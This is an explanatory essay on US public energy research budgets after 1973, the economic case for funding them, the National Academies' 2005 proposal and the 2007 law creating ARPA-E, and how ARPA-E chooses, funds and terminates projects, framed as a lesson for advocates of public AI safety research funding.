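# Philanthropic advocacy for public energy research budgets and the creation of ARPA-E

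## Why governments pay for energy research, and where US budgets stood in 2005

US federal spending on energy research roughly tripled after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, peaked around 1980 and had lost more than half its value by the late 1980s. From 2005, scientists, business leaders and philanthropic foundations pressed Congress to raise it again, mainly because of climate change and dependence on imported oil. The best-known agency from that period is the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a part of the Department of Energy that funds high-risk work on energy technology. A National Academies committee recommended it in 2005, Congress wrote it into law in 2007, and it received its first funding in 2009.

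Whether ARPA-E worked and whether philanthropic advocacy brought it about are separate questions. Foundations could have had no part in creating a good agency, or could have campaigned successfully for a poor one. People who now ask governments to fund AI safety research (work on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and reducing the harm they could do) face a similar task, so both questions matter to them.

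### Two market failures

Some of the largest companies in the world sell energy and could afford to pay for energy research themselves. Economists usually justify public funding by arguing that markets fail here in two ways at once. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) gives the standard account.

The first failure is that a firm that develops something new cannot keep all of the benefit. Rivals copy what they learn from the product, patents only partly stop them, and competition holds the price below what many buyers would have paid. Economists use the term "knowledge spillovers" for the benefits that go to people who did not pay for the research. Because the firm does not count these benefits, it does less research than would be good for society. Nemet's 2007 doctoral dissertation, *Policy and Innovation in Low-Carbon Energy Technologies*, compared eight studies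 of the returns to research and found an average return of 25 percent for the investing firm and 66 percent for the public. The latest of those studies dates from 1993 and their estimates vary a good deal, though economists have since measured spillovers from Department of Energy grants directly. In theory, firms could also do too much research, because a firm may do it mainly to take sales from a rival. Jaffe and colleagues cite evidence that the spillovers are larger than this effect.

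The second failure is unpriced pollution. The owner of a power plant pays for steel and labor but not for the damage from the plant's carbon dioxide, and so has no financial reason to pay more for cleaner equipment. This shrinks the market for clean technology, which reduces the reward for inventing it.

An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose a company can spend $100 million to develop a turbine that would save its users $120 million in running costs and prevent $60 million of pollution damage. Society would get $180 million of benefit for $100 million, so the project is worth doing. But the company can keep only half of the users' savings before rivals copy the design, and nobody pays it for cleaner air. It would take in $60 million and lose $40 million, so it drops the project.

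If the government taxes pollution at the full value of the damage, the turbine becomes worth $60 million more to buyers because it lets them avoid the tax. Rivals' copies do the same, so the company again keeps only half of the added value. Its income rises to $90 million, but it still loses $10 million. A research grant of slightly more than $10 million would make the project profitable. Without the tax, the grant would have to exceed $40 million.

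Like most economists, Jaffe and colleagues believe a price on emissions is the most efficient single policy against climate change, and they warn that research support becomes costly when governments use it as a substitute. They still defend research support, partly because the United States had put off any serious climate policy and research was one of the few tools left. They add that a government cannot credibly promise today what it will charge for carbon in twenty years, but it can pay for research this year.

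None of this shows that any particular program is worth its cost. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that the government wasted a lot of money in the 1970s on breeder reactors (which produce more nuclear fuel than they use) and synthetic fuels. Research on solar cells in the same years brought significant benefits, and a National Research Council review in 2001 found that a handful of very good programs had justified the spending on a whole portfolio. More money may also raise scientists' pay before it increases the amount of research, because scientists are in short supply at first. Research grants also do little about some obstacles. In *Contesting the Frontier*, Hart (2026) lists the market power of incumbents, the need for many parties to change at the same time, and uncertainty about future policy. He doubts that basic research and support for startups will often bring lasting progress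 without other measures.

### The budget from its peak to 2005

Before the embargo, most federal energy research was nuclear. Dooley (2008), in *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D*, puts the nuclear share in the 1960s at more than 70 percent. The first federal programs for solar energy, geothermal energy and energy conservation started in 1974, and spending on renewable energy rose from $32 million that year to $1.36 billion in 1979. The total energy research budget rose from $2.45 billion in 1974 to $7.47 billion in 1980. These amounts are in 2005 dollars, and the totals include basic energy science and some demonstration (building large first plants to show that a technology works at scale). The government spent almost a quarter of its energy research money for 1961 to 2008 in the seven years from 1974 to 1980.

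Oil then became cheap again, and the Reagan administration held that government should pay only for what the market would not deliver in reasonable time. The breeder reactor, the synthetic fuel program and the large solar demonstrations all ended in the 1980s. The budget had fallen to $3.15 billion by 1988, according to Dooley. Basic science's share of it rose from about a fifth at the start of the 1980s to nearly half by 1995.

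Nemet's dissertation carries the figures to 2005 and adds what companies spent. He uses 2002 dollars and does not list demonstration separately.

| Year | Federal energy research ($ billion, 2002 dollars) | Company energy research ($ billion, 2002 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 2.5 | no figure |
| 1979 | 8.0 | no figure |
| 1985 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1991 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1997 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 2003 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
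| 2005 | 3.4 | no figure |

The public budget in 2005 was about 58 percent below its peak, which came in 1979 by Nemet's figures and in 1978 by Hart's. Hart reports that federal funding had not returned to its peak level by 2026. Energy's share of all federal research fell even more steeply, because spending on health and defense research grew. Dooley puts that share above 10 percent from 1977 to 1981 and at about 1 percent since the mid-1990s, while Nemet's budget tables imply nearer 3 percent for 2005. One likely reason for the difference between these estimates is that the White House budget office counted basic energy science under general science from fiscal year 1998.

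Private spending on energy research held steady through the 1980s while the federal budget fell, but then it declined too. Nemet estimates that US energy companies spent 0.23 percent of their revenue on research between 1988 and 2003, down from an average of 1.1 percent between 1975 and 1987. Drug, software and computer companies routinely spend between 5 and 15 percent. Nemet blames part of the decline on electricity deregulation, which left utilities unsure of their future and less willing to share research costs. The budget of their joint research institute shrank to a third of its former size.

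Campaigners for larger budgets later cited these percentages often. Gates and Holliday (2010), the heads of Microsoft and (until 2009) DuPont, used them in a Washington Post column and gave another reason for the industry's low research spending. They wrote that a new kind of television might cost $10 million to develop and can be built on an existing assembly line, while a new source of electric power can cost several billion dollars and still fail. Power plants also last fifty years or more, so customers seldom need a new one. By this explanation, low research spending is partly a sensible response to the nature of the business, and comparing energy companies with drug companies overstates how far they fall short. That does not mean the public should be content with so little research.

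### Early calls for a multiple of the budget

Experts had been calling for more public spending on energy research since the 1990s. Margolis and Kammen (1999), in *Underinvestment*, warned that energy research budgets were shrinking across industrialized countries. A committee of presidential advisers in 1997 and the National Commission on Energy Policy in 2004 each recommended doubling the federal energy research budget.

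Daniel Kammen, an energy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gregory Nemet, then his doctoral student, proposed far more than that. In *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*, a short article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Kammen and Nemet (2005) called for $15 billion to $30 billion a year, which they described as five to ten times the level at the time. They also made the argument in an academic journal article, *U.S. energy research and development* (Nemet and Kammen, 2007). Nemet's dissertation, which draws on that article, gives the calculation.

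They took their method from Schock, Fulkerson and colleagues (1997), in *How Much is Energy R&D Worth?*, who treated research as insurance. The value of the insurance is V = C × p × E, where C is the cost that society may face, p the probability that it will face it, and E the share of the cost that research can be expected to remove. For climate change they reasoned as follows:

- Better technology would save the world about $1 trillion if it had to hold carbon dioxide in the air at 550 parts per million, roughly double the level before industrialization. The US share, in line with its emissions, is a quarter of that, or $250 billion.
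- The probability that the world will have to hold that level or a lower one is 25 percent.
- Research has a 50 to 80 percent chance of producing the technology.

Spread over fifteen years, this comes to $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Adding three other risks (oil price shocks, urban air pollution and disruptions such as power failures) raised the total to between $5 billion and $8 billion a year. The Department of Energy was then spending about $1.3 billion on energy technology, a figure that leaves out basic science and does not separate demonstration from research. A later version, *How Much Is Energy Research & Development Worth as Insurance?* (Schock, Fulkerson and colleagues, 1999), raised the total to more than $12 billion.

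Nemet kept most of the inputs that Schock and colleagues used in 1999 but changed the probability of a limit on carbon dioxide. They had allowed for several possible limits and a 35 percent chance that none would be necessary. Nemet took 550 parts per million as the goal and set its probability at 1, which put the climate part of the total at $6 billion to $27 billion a year in 2005 dollars. He added half the value of insuring against the other risks, because he assumed climate research would already cover the other half. The total was $11 billion to $32 billion a year, or about three to ten times the budget at the time. From that range he picked two scenarios, five times and ten times the budget.

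The total therefore depends heavily on the choice of probabilities. With those that Schock and colleagues used in 1999, the same formula yields a little under half of Nemet's climate figure, and the total falls to roughly $8 billion to $17 billion, or two to five times the 2005 budget. That is still a strong case for an increase, but a smaller one. The formula also cannot show that Kammen and Nemet's sum "would be sufficient to stabilize" carbon dioxide, as they wrote. It estimates the most that a prudent buyer should pay for the chance of better technology, not what the technology would cost to develop.

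They also argued that such growth was feasible because the government had run programs of similar size before. Apollo cost $23.8 billion in its peak year, in 2002 dollars, and the medical research budget reached $28.4 billion when it doubled around 2000. A tenfold energy program would have peaked at $34.0 billion, more than either, and of the six past programs they compared, only two defense build-ups were larger. Nemet found no sign that big programs had drawn money away from other research; if anything, other research grew in the same years. But his test used about thirty annual observations, and the result may only reflect that all research budgets tend to grow in good times.

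In *Energy Research (Letter)*, a prompt reply in the same magazine, Runci, Clarke and Dooley (2006) objected that climate change differs in important ways from the energy crises of the 1970s, so a larger budget might also need a different research strategy.

### How a program gets money, and who may lobby for it

Each year, normally in February, the president sends Congress a budget request, which has political weight but no legal force. Congress then passes two kinds of law. An authorization creates a program and may name a funding level, but it provides no money. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. Different committees write the two. Members who care about science or energy can authorize a generous sum with little effect on other programs, but the appropriations committees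 have to fit any money they provide within a fixed total. If Congress misses the 1 October deadline, it usually extends the previous year's spending for a time and allows no new programs to start. Advocates of a new agency therefore have to secure both an authorization and an appropriation, and they have to secure the appropriation again every year.

Tax law limits how charitable money can be used for lobbying. A private foundation, typically funded by a single family or company, must pay a 20 percent excise tax on whatever it spends on lobbying, and most foundations do none. A public charity, which draws on many donors, may lobby as long as this is not a substantial part of its work. It can instead choose a dollar limit on its lobbying, which starts at 20 percent of its first $500,000 of yearly spending and never exceeds $1 million.

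These rules define lobbying narrowly, however. It means, roughly, urging legislators to support or oppose specific legislation, or urging the public to press them to do so. A foundation may fund nonpartisan research that supports or opposes a bill if the research presents the facts fairly and does not call on readers to contact Congress. It may answer a committee's written request for technical advice. It may also give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying.

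This is why foundations that want a larger public budget tend to pay for reports, expert councils and think tanks. The ClimateWorks Foundation, for example, paid for the American Energy Innovation Council and shared its staffing with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The council is the group of executives that Gates and Holliday announced in their column, and it later set its own budget target.

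## From a National Academies report to a law without money, 2005–2008

The proposal for ARPA-E came out of a study of American competitiveness. In 2005 Senators Lamar Alexander, a Republican, and Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat, asked the National Academies what federal policymakers should do to keep the country competitive in science and technology. The Academies are private bodies that advise the government on science. Representatives Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican, and Bart Gordon, a Democrat, wrote in support. The House Science Committee Democrats, in *Gordon Marks 50 Years of Defense Innovation* (2008), credit all four with the request.

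The academies formed a committee of company heads, academics and Nobel laureates under Norman Augustine, the retired chief executive of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Its members included Steven Chu, a Nobel-winning physicist who ran Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and later argued for ARPA-E before Congress. They also included Charles Holliday, then the head of DuPont, who later co-wrote the 2010 column about energy research with Bill Gates. In October 2005 the committee released *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, which made 20 recommendations on schools, universities, research and economic policy, including the creation of ARPA-E.

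### What the committee recommended

The committee wanted an agency inside the Department of Energy modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that paid for the forerunner of the internet. The new agency would fund research that was too risky for companies but could bring large benefits. It would have a very small staff, replaced every three to four years, do no research of its own, and stop programs that were not working. Its budget would start at $300 million and rise to $1 billion a year over five or six years, after which the agency would be evaluated.

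The committee based these sums on the budget history of other new research programs and on the importance of the task. It did not estimate how much energy research the country needed. Kammen and Nemet had tried to do so in the same year, and even at full size the agency would have added only a small part of the $15 billion to $30 billion a year that they wanted.

ARPA-E was also the only one of the 20 recommendations without unanimous support. Lee Raymond, then the head of ExxonMobil and the only committee member from the energy industry, dissented because he opposed further government involvement in energy markets. At least one other member supported the idea reluctantly because he or she doubted that DARPA's methods would suit a field in which the government is not the customer. The committee had taken no outside advice or testimony on the proposal. These details come from *Should Congress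 Establish "ARPA-E," the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy?* (2006), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing that March. Opponents at the hearing stressed that Raymond knew the energy business better than his colleagues on the committee. Boehlert, who chaired the hearing, suggested that the dissent might also reflect the risk that new technology could make the industry's existing assets worthless.

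### From Gordon's first bill to the America COMPETES Act

Gordon, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, introduced the first House bill, H.R. 4435, in late 2005. He added his own goal of cutting US energy imports by 20 percent within ten years. In the Senate, Alexander, Bingaman and two colleagues put ARPA-E into a wider energy bill, S. 2197. By March 2006, according to Gordon, two-thirds of the Senate had signed on to legislation based on the academies' report, with equal numbers from each party.

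The idea made less progress in the Republican-controlled House. President Bush had responded to the report in January 2006 with a plan to double the budgets of three agencies that fund basic research, including the Department of Energy's Office of Science, but he left out ARPA-E. Boehlert called himself an "open-minded skeptic". That autumn the House passed a research bill, H.R. 6203, that would only have had the academies study the ARPA-E proposal further. The bill died when the Senate did not take it up.

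Democrats won the House in November 2006. Boehlert left Congress, and Gordon became chairman of the committee. His new bill, H.R. 364, authorized $300 million for 2008, rising to $915 million by 2013, close to what the academies' committee had proposed. *ARPA-E Gains Momentum* (American Institute of Physics, 2007) reported that all four witnesses at the House hearing in April 2007 supported the agency but thought the funding was far too low. The same week, the Senate passed its own version, which specified no amount.

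The two chambers settled on the America COMPETES Act, which Bush signed on 9 August 2007. Congress authorized $300 million for ARPA-E in fiscal year 2008 and "such sums as are necessary" for the next two years, dropping the planned rise to $1 billion. The House Committee on Science and Technology, in *President Signs America COMPETES Act*, put the law's authorizations for science, technology, engineering and mathematics education at $33.6 billion over three years. The $300 million for ARPA-E was less than 1 percent of that amount. Bush still opposed the new agency but signed the law because it shared the aims of his own plan, according to Stine (2008) in *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service.

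### The objections and the replies

The most common objection was about money. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman and John Marburger, the president's science adviser, wrote to Congress in 2007 that they supported the aims of ARPA-E but opposed a new bureaucracy that "would drain resources from priority basic research efforts". A year earlier, Bush had asked for a 14 percent increase, about $500 million, for the Office of Science, and Boehlert did not believe Congress could pay for both that and ARPA-E. Judy Biggert, who chaired the energy subcommittee, expected ARPA-E's money to come out of the department's other research programs.

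Chu replied that the academies wanted new money for ARPA-E and had ranked basic research as a higher priority than the agency. Boehlert then asked the five witnesses whether they would support ARPA-E if its budget came from the Office of Science, and none would. When Congress created ARPA-E, it put the agency outside the Office of Science, ostensibly to protect that office's budget, as Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (2007) reported. Congress also required a separate budget request for the agency. These rules made it harder for the department to move money between the two unnoticed, but both still competed for money in the same annual appropriations bill.

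Some critics feared that the national laboratories, the Department of Energy's large research centers, would take most of ARPA-E's money and spend it on work they already did. They pointed out that DARPA had no laboratories of its own and kept its distance from the military's. The law as passed allowed federally funded research centers to receive awards as members of a consortium with universities or companies.

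Another objection was that ARPA-E would have no customer like DARPA's. The military buys much of what comes out of DARPA's research and worries less about price than a household or a power company does. David Mowery, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the 2006 hearing that new technologies are usually expensive and unreliable at first and improve as people use them. He said the Pentagon can buy early versions until they improve, which an energy research agency cannot do.

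Chu replied that defense companies, not the Pentagon, turn DARPA's results into products, and that energy companies could do the same. He also expected proven technologies to find capital because clean energy had a huge potential world market. This only partly answers Mowery's point, because defense companies invest expecting the Pentagon to buy, whereas buyers of cleaner energy had little reason to pay extra while pollution was free.

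Boehlert thought the debate about research missed the main problem, weak demand. Carmakers already had the technology to make cars more fuel-efficient, he said, but were not using it. Chu largely agreed about efficiency, which he called mainly a matter of regulation and taxes, but he said the country also needed new sources of energy. Jaffe and colleagues' account of two market failures supports both men, since weak demand limits what research can do on its own but does not remove the case for it. Boehlert also admitted that his committee had no power over demand, because it could authorize research programs but not a carbon tax.

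Biggert doubted that the country needed a new agency. Congress had copied DARPA once before, for the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and few people thought the copy had worked. She also said that DARPA had turned down scientists in her district who had found a cheap way to make titanium powder, and gave them a small sum only after they had raised private money and built a pilot plant. This is one case, chosen by an opponent, but it is a good reason not to assume that DARPA always takes the risks that others avoid.

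Supporters replied that the Department of Energy had a gap between its Office of Science, whose research they considered too basic to produce energy technology, and its applied programs, which they said made small improvements to existing technology. Critics said the department could fix those programs instead. The homeland security agency's poor results were not conclusive evidence against ARPA-E, because committee staff blamed them partly on a preference for short-term projects, which ARPA-E could avoid. In 2006, supporters could cite DARPA's record in a different field, but they had no evidence that the model would work for energy.

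When Bush signed the law, the White House (2007) also complained that ARPA-E was an agency for "late-stage technology development more appropriately left to the private sector". This poorly described the academies' proposal, which was for early research that companies would not fund. But the complaint had some basis in the law, which allowed the agency to spend up to half its money on work with outside partners to demonstrate technology and pass it on to users.

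### Why no money followed

The table shows how the sums shrank between the committee's proposal and the summer of 2008. The authorized $300 million includes demonstration, and none of the other figures separates demonstration from research.

| Step | Amount for ARPA-E |
|---|---|
| Academies' committee, 2005 | $300 million in the first year, rising to $1 billion a year |
| H.R. 364, 2007 | $300 million in 2008, rising to $915 million in 2013 |
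| America COMPETES Act, 2007 | $300 million authorized for fiscal year 2008, no fixed sum for 2009 and 2010 |
| Appropriation for fiscal year 2008 | nothing |
| President's request for fiscal year 2009 | nothing |
| House Appropriations Committee draft for fiscal year 2009 | $15 million |
| Senate Appropriations Committee bill for fiscal year 2009 | nothing |

The president's opposition was one reason ARPA-E went unfunded. On the day Bush signed the act, the White House announced that his 2009 budget would not include "excessive or duplicative funding" based on it. Marburger told Congress in February 2008 that basic research at the Office of Science was a better investment and needed the money more. As alternatives that served some of the same aims, the administration requested $100 million for new research centers under the Office of Science and planned six projects to link the department's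 basic and applied research.

Congress could have funded ARPA-E without his support, but the appropriations committees offered little or nothing. The House committee's $15 million was a twentieth of what Congress had authorized for the previous year. ARPA-E was competing for money with the Office of Science, which had the support of the president, the academies and most of ARPA-E's own advocates. Chu and the other witnesses had said that basic research should come first, and in a tight budget that priority left ARPA-E with nothing.

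Supporters looked for ways to fund ARPA-E outside the yearly budget process. Some witnesses had warned that an agency meant to take risks could not survive if its budget depended on a yearly vote. Members of Congress introduced bills to pay for the agency with money from carbon permit sales, offshore oil and gas leases, or exchanges of crude oil from the government's emergency reserve. Stine warned in August 2008 that all these plans would meet resistance in Congress. The agency did not open until April 2009, after President Obama and a Democratic Congress had put $400 million for it into the economic stimulus law, as Roll Call's *Energy* later recounted.

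### Who caused the authorization

Party control of the House probably decided when Congress agreed to create ARPA-E. The best evidence is a comparison of 2006 with 2007. In both years, supporters had the same report, the Senate was favorable, and the White House was opposed. The House asked only for another study in 2006 but agreed to create the agency in 2007. The main change in between was that Democrats had taken the House and Gordon had taken over the committee from a skeptic. Other things changed too, including growing concern about climate change, so the comparison is not proof.

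The Office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi (2007) called the act an achievement of the "Democratic-led Congress". That description is fair for the House but leaves out the Republican senators who had sponsored ARPA-E from the start. Pelosi deserved some credit herself, because as minority leader she had proposed a similar energy initiative in November 2005, one month after the academies' report.

How much the academies added is harder to judge, because copying DARPA was an old idea. Stine lists proposals for a civilian version from the late 1980s onward, including one for renewable energy in Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. The Department of Energy had run a small program for high-risk energy research from 1977 to 2000. Others outside government were also making the case, for example in The American Interest's *Power Play* (2006). Gordon himself said that Augustine's committee had mostly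 collected recommendations that people had made "over and over".

Yet none of the earlier proposals had produced an ARPA-E. The report gave Congress a specific plan with a budget, and it gave the plan credibility. Even Boehlert, who doubted the idea, said that Congress had to treat it seriously and respectfully because it came from the academies. The report also put ARPA-E into a package with science teaching and basic research, which both parties wanted. Outside that package, the agency would probably have had to pass as a separate energy bill against the president's opposition. The academies were responding to four legislators who had asked for advice, and three of them, Alexander, Bingaman and Gordon, sponsored ARPA-E bills within months of receiving it.

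Companies and universities contributed mainly people. Executives and academics sat on Augustine's committee, and company heads and university presidents met cabinet officers in December 2005 to discuss competitiveness. This shows support for the package as a whole, but there is less evidence that companies wanted ARPA-E in particular, and the one energy executive on the committee opposed it. Melanie Kenderdine of the Gas Technology Institute, an industry research body, supported the idea in 2006 as long as Congress funded it properly. Two academics on the committee, Chu and Charles Vest, testified for it. Universities stood to gain from the new grants, but more from the basic research budgets, which the committee had ranked higher.

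There is little sign that foundations paid for the report or lobbied for the bill. Neither Stine's history nor the press releases from Gordon's committee credit a foundation with doing either, but this is weak evidence because such documents rarely name funders. The report's list of sponsors and the tax filings of groups that lobbied for the act would be a better test. The committee did illustrate its case with a list of promising technologies from the National Commission on Energy Policy, which the Hewlett Foundation and other foundations had set up in 2002. Foundations thus helped pay for some of the expert work the committee used, but that is far less than causing Congress to create ARPA-E. The American Energy Innovation Council could not have caused it either, because it was formed in 2010, almost three years after Bush signed the law.

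## How ARPA-E started in 2009, and how it chooses, manages and stops projects

ARPA-E received $400 million from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the stimulus law of February 2009. This was a third more than Congress had authorized for the agency's first year. The regular 2009 budget added $15 million for running costs. The new energy secretary, Steven Chu, had been one of the agency's early advocates.

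Department staff expected setting up the agency to take about a year. Their superiors wanted it sooner, so the staff hired people and drafted the first call for proposals at the same time, according to the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*, a chapter of a 2017 assessment. The first employees had worked with energy startups and venture capital. They did not assume that the agency should copy DARPA, but they eventually adopted much of DARPA's structure, with advice from one of its former deputy directors. On 21 October 2009 the Senate confirmed Arun Majumdar as ARPA-E's first director. He was an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and had helped run energy research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Chu's old laboratory.

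### The first awards

Five days later, on 26 October, Chu announced 37 awards worth $151 million. Applicants had sent in about 3,700 concept papers, which are short outlines of an idea. The agency invited 334 of them to submit full applications (press reports at the time said 300). About 500 experts reviewed the full applications. About one concept paper in a hundred led to an award, as did about one full application in nine. The National Academies' later list shows 41 projects and $175 million for this round, so ARPA-E apparently added a few.

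*ARPA-E Makes First Awards* (2009), from AIP's FYI, reprinted a statement by Bart Gordon, who had steered the ARPA-E bill through the House. Gordon took the number of concept papers as proof of a "pent-up hunger" for such funding. That number shows that many researchers wanted the money, but not how many good ideas had gone unfunded, because concept papers take little effort to write and private capital was scarce in 2009.

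Small businesses won 43 percent of the awards, universities and other educational institutions 35 percent, and large companies 19 percent. No national laboratory led a project, though several were partners, so this round did not bear out critics' fear in 2006 that the laboratories would take most of the money. *DOE names winners of long-shot energy research grants* (Physics Today, 2009) describes some of the projects. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $6.9 million for a liquid-metal battery that could store wind and solar power cheaply. A company called 1366 Technologies received $4 million to make silicon wafers for solar cells directly from molten silicon. The company said this could halve the cost of installing solar power.

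Chu said that many of the projects would fail, but he thought the awards would be among the government's best investments if "even one or two" of them transformed energy technology. On that view, the agency should try to raise the value of its few best results, even if more of its projects fail. ARPA-E chooses and manages projects with this aim.

### How a program starts

The 2009 round was open to ideas from any field of energy. ARPA-E held open calls again in 2012 and 2015, and they accounted for about a third of its funding. Most of the rest went to focused programs, each of which pays several teams to work on one technical problem. A program director designs the program, recommends which projects to fund and then manages them. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues called this way of funding research the "ARPA model" in 2018.

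ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers as program directors for renewable three-year terms. Congress exempted these jobs from civil service rules, so the agency can hire quickly and pay more than other parts of the department. It had about 15 program directors in 2017. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) traced the careers of 32 past and present directors, all of whom had research doctorates. About a third had worked only in industry, slightly fewer only in universities, and the rest in both. Supporters of short terms argue that people who cannot make a career at the agency have no reason to build a safe record there. But directors will soon look for work in the field they are funding, which may give them other reasons for caution.

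Candidates for program director usually propose a program as part of their job interview. Once hired, they look for what the agency calls "white space", promising research that neither companies nor other government programs are funding. They read the literature, visit laboratories and companies, and ask colleagues elsewhere in the department what they already fund. One early director spent six months talking to people who worked on power grids. Another said that blank stares, or being told that something would never work, were signs of being on the right track. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits such gaps, where technologies are at an early stage and good ideas have trouble finding support.

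The program director then invites experts to a workshop to discuss what is possible and how ambitious the targets should be. Afterwards, the other program directors try to find fault with the plan. Several former directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. If the head of the agency approves the revised plan, ARPA-E publishes a call for proposals with numerical targets.

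ARPA-E's targets can be very specific. In a 2010 program, it sought electric-car batteries that stored at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than about $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. The agency left the choice of technology to applicants, and it funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing methods and batteries without lithium.

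### From concept paper to award

Applicants first write a concept paper of five to seven pages. Outside experts score it, with likely impact and scientific merit each counting for half of the score. The agency then tells applicants whether it encourages a full application. This saves people with little chance of success from writing a long proposal.

New reviewers then score the full applications from 1 to 5. Under the usual weights, impact, scientific merit and the team's qualifications each count for 30 percent and the management plan for 10 percent. Applicants see the reviewers' comments and can send a short reply, which DARPA does not allow. The program director weighs the application, the reviews and the reply, and recommends which projects to fund. The head of the agency makes the final decision but almost always follows the recommendation. The National Academies counted 10,227 concept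 papers and 2,335 full applications through the end of 2015. ARPA-E selected 24 percent of the full applications, and about 5 percent of applicants got through both stages.

ARPA-E's selection process resembles ordinary peer review until the last step. Many public research agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, collect scores from outside experts, rank the proposals and fund them from the top until the money runs out, but ARPA-E treats the scores only as advice.

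There is evidence for and against giving directors this freedom. In a randomized study by Boudreau and colleagues that the National Academies cite, reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, the kind ARPA-E wants. But scores also contain useful information. Li and Agha found that among funded medical research grants, those with clearly worse scores later produced 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. Overruling even an imperfect score can also be a mistake. In another study, people whom managers hired despite low test scores tended to leave their jobs sooner.

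### When a lower-scoring proposal is the better choice

In a hypothetical case, five reviewers score two proposals that would cost the same. Proposal A gets a 4 from every reviewer, and proposal B gets 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2. An agency that ranks proposals by average score would fund A, which averages 4.0 to B's 3.8. A director looking for a very large success may prefer B, because three reviewers gave it the highest possible score.

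That is right only if B's possible benefit makes up for its lower chance of success. Suppose A has a 50 percent chance of producing a technology worth $10 million, and B has a 10 percent chance of producing one worth $100 million. On average, A is worth $5 million and B is worth $10 million. If B's chance were below 5 percent, A would be the better choice.

The high scores must also reflect a real chance of a large benefit, not just enthusiasm for a fashionable topic. If the two critics are the only reviewers who know the chemistry, and they have noticed a reaction that would ruin the device, B is worth nothing, however much the other three like it. If they merely doubt that the team can solve a hard problem, B may still be the better bet. A director who understands the field and reads the comments may be able to tell these cases apart, which an average score cannot do. A director who can't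 tell them apart will only add errors by overruling the scores.

The funder also needs many such projects. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 35 percent with ten projects and less than 2 percent with forty. Finally, Congress and the public have to accept that most projects fail, or directors will soon return to safe choices.

### What ARPA-E's records show about selection

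Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to test whether program directors depart from the scores. They studied 1,216 full proposals to focused programs between 2009 and 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31 percent. For each program, they identified the proposals that would have won if the agency had taken the same number from the top of the ranking. Of the 165 projects completed by the end of 2015, 55 percent had an average score too low to be selected that way.

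If the directors had chosen at random, the share would have been about 69 percent. The scores therefore had some influence, but not much. Each extra point on the average score was associated with a 19 percentage point higher chance of selection, compared with 47 percentage points under a strict ranking. Several directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read only the comments.

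The directors also tended to choose proposals like B, which divided the reviewers, over others with the same average score. A high top score helped a proposal and a low bottom score did it little harm, so one enthusiastic reviewer could outweigh a hostile one. Most proposals had only two to four reviews, which makes disagreement hard to measure. The finding about high top scores is more reliable than the one about disagreement. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of a high top score became stronger, but the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically significant.

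Another possible explanation, besides a taste for risk, is that directors want several different approaches in each program. They may turn down a high-scoring proposal because it resembles one they have already chosen. Outside reviewers cannot take such overlap into account because each sees only a few proposals.

Whether the directors chose well is harder to judge. Goldstein and Kearney compared the low-scoring projects with the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private funding or a new company. They found no significant difference in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the other two, projects whose lowest score was poor were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of these results. With 15 comparisons, these differences may be due to chance, but they may also mean that directors should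 listen to critics more.

With only 165 projects, "no significant difference" is also a weak result. For example, the estimates are compatible with low-scoring projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to lead to a patent application. And a project can produce papers and patents in its first few years without ever changing how people use energy.

Most importantly, nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E rejected would have achieved with its money. The National Academies nevertheless wrote of "strong and consistent evidence" that the chosen projects could do at least as well as those that a stricter use of scores would have selected. That claim is stronger than the data can support, and the National Academies acknowledged in the same chapter that too few projects had been completed for a regression analysis. Their assessment is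 also not independent confirmation, because they had hired Goldstein and Kearney to analyze the records. Goldstein and Kearney's paper has not been peer reviewed, and Kearney discloses that he invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. The records do show that directors used their freedom often, with no obvious early harm to results.

### Milestones, changes and early termination

After selection, the agency and the team spend about three months negotiating a budget and a list of milestones. They work backwards from the result they hope for to the steps needed to reach it. Some milestones are "go/no-go" points, at which the agency can end the project if the team has missed its target. These typically start early in the second year. Teams tend to propose targets they know they can reach, and the agency pushes for harder ones. The average award was between $2 million and $3 million,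 and most projects lasted two to three years. Large companies normally had to pay at least 20 percent of a project's cost, while universities could pay as little as 5 percent.

ARPA-E sets aside the whole cost of a project at the start. This partly protects its research from the yearly budget vote, because a later cut can prevent new projects but does not leave those already under way without funding.

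Most ARPA-E awards are cooperative agreements, which let the agency take part in the research and redirect it. Most other grant programs leave researchers largely alone once they have the money. An ARPA-E program director visits the team and reviews its progress at least every three months. The director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it may not recover. The National Academies found that 55 percent of these quarterly ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. A red project had about a one in three chance of a better rating in the next quarter.

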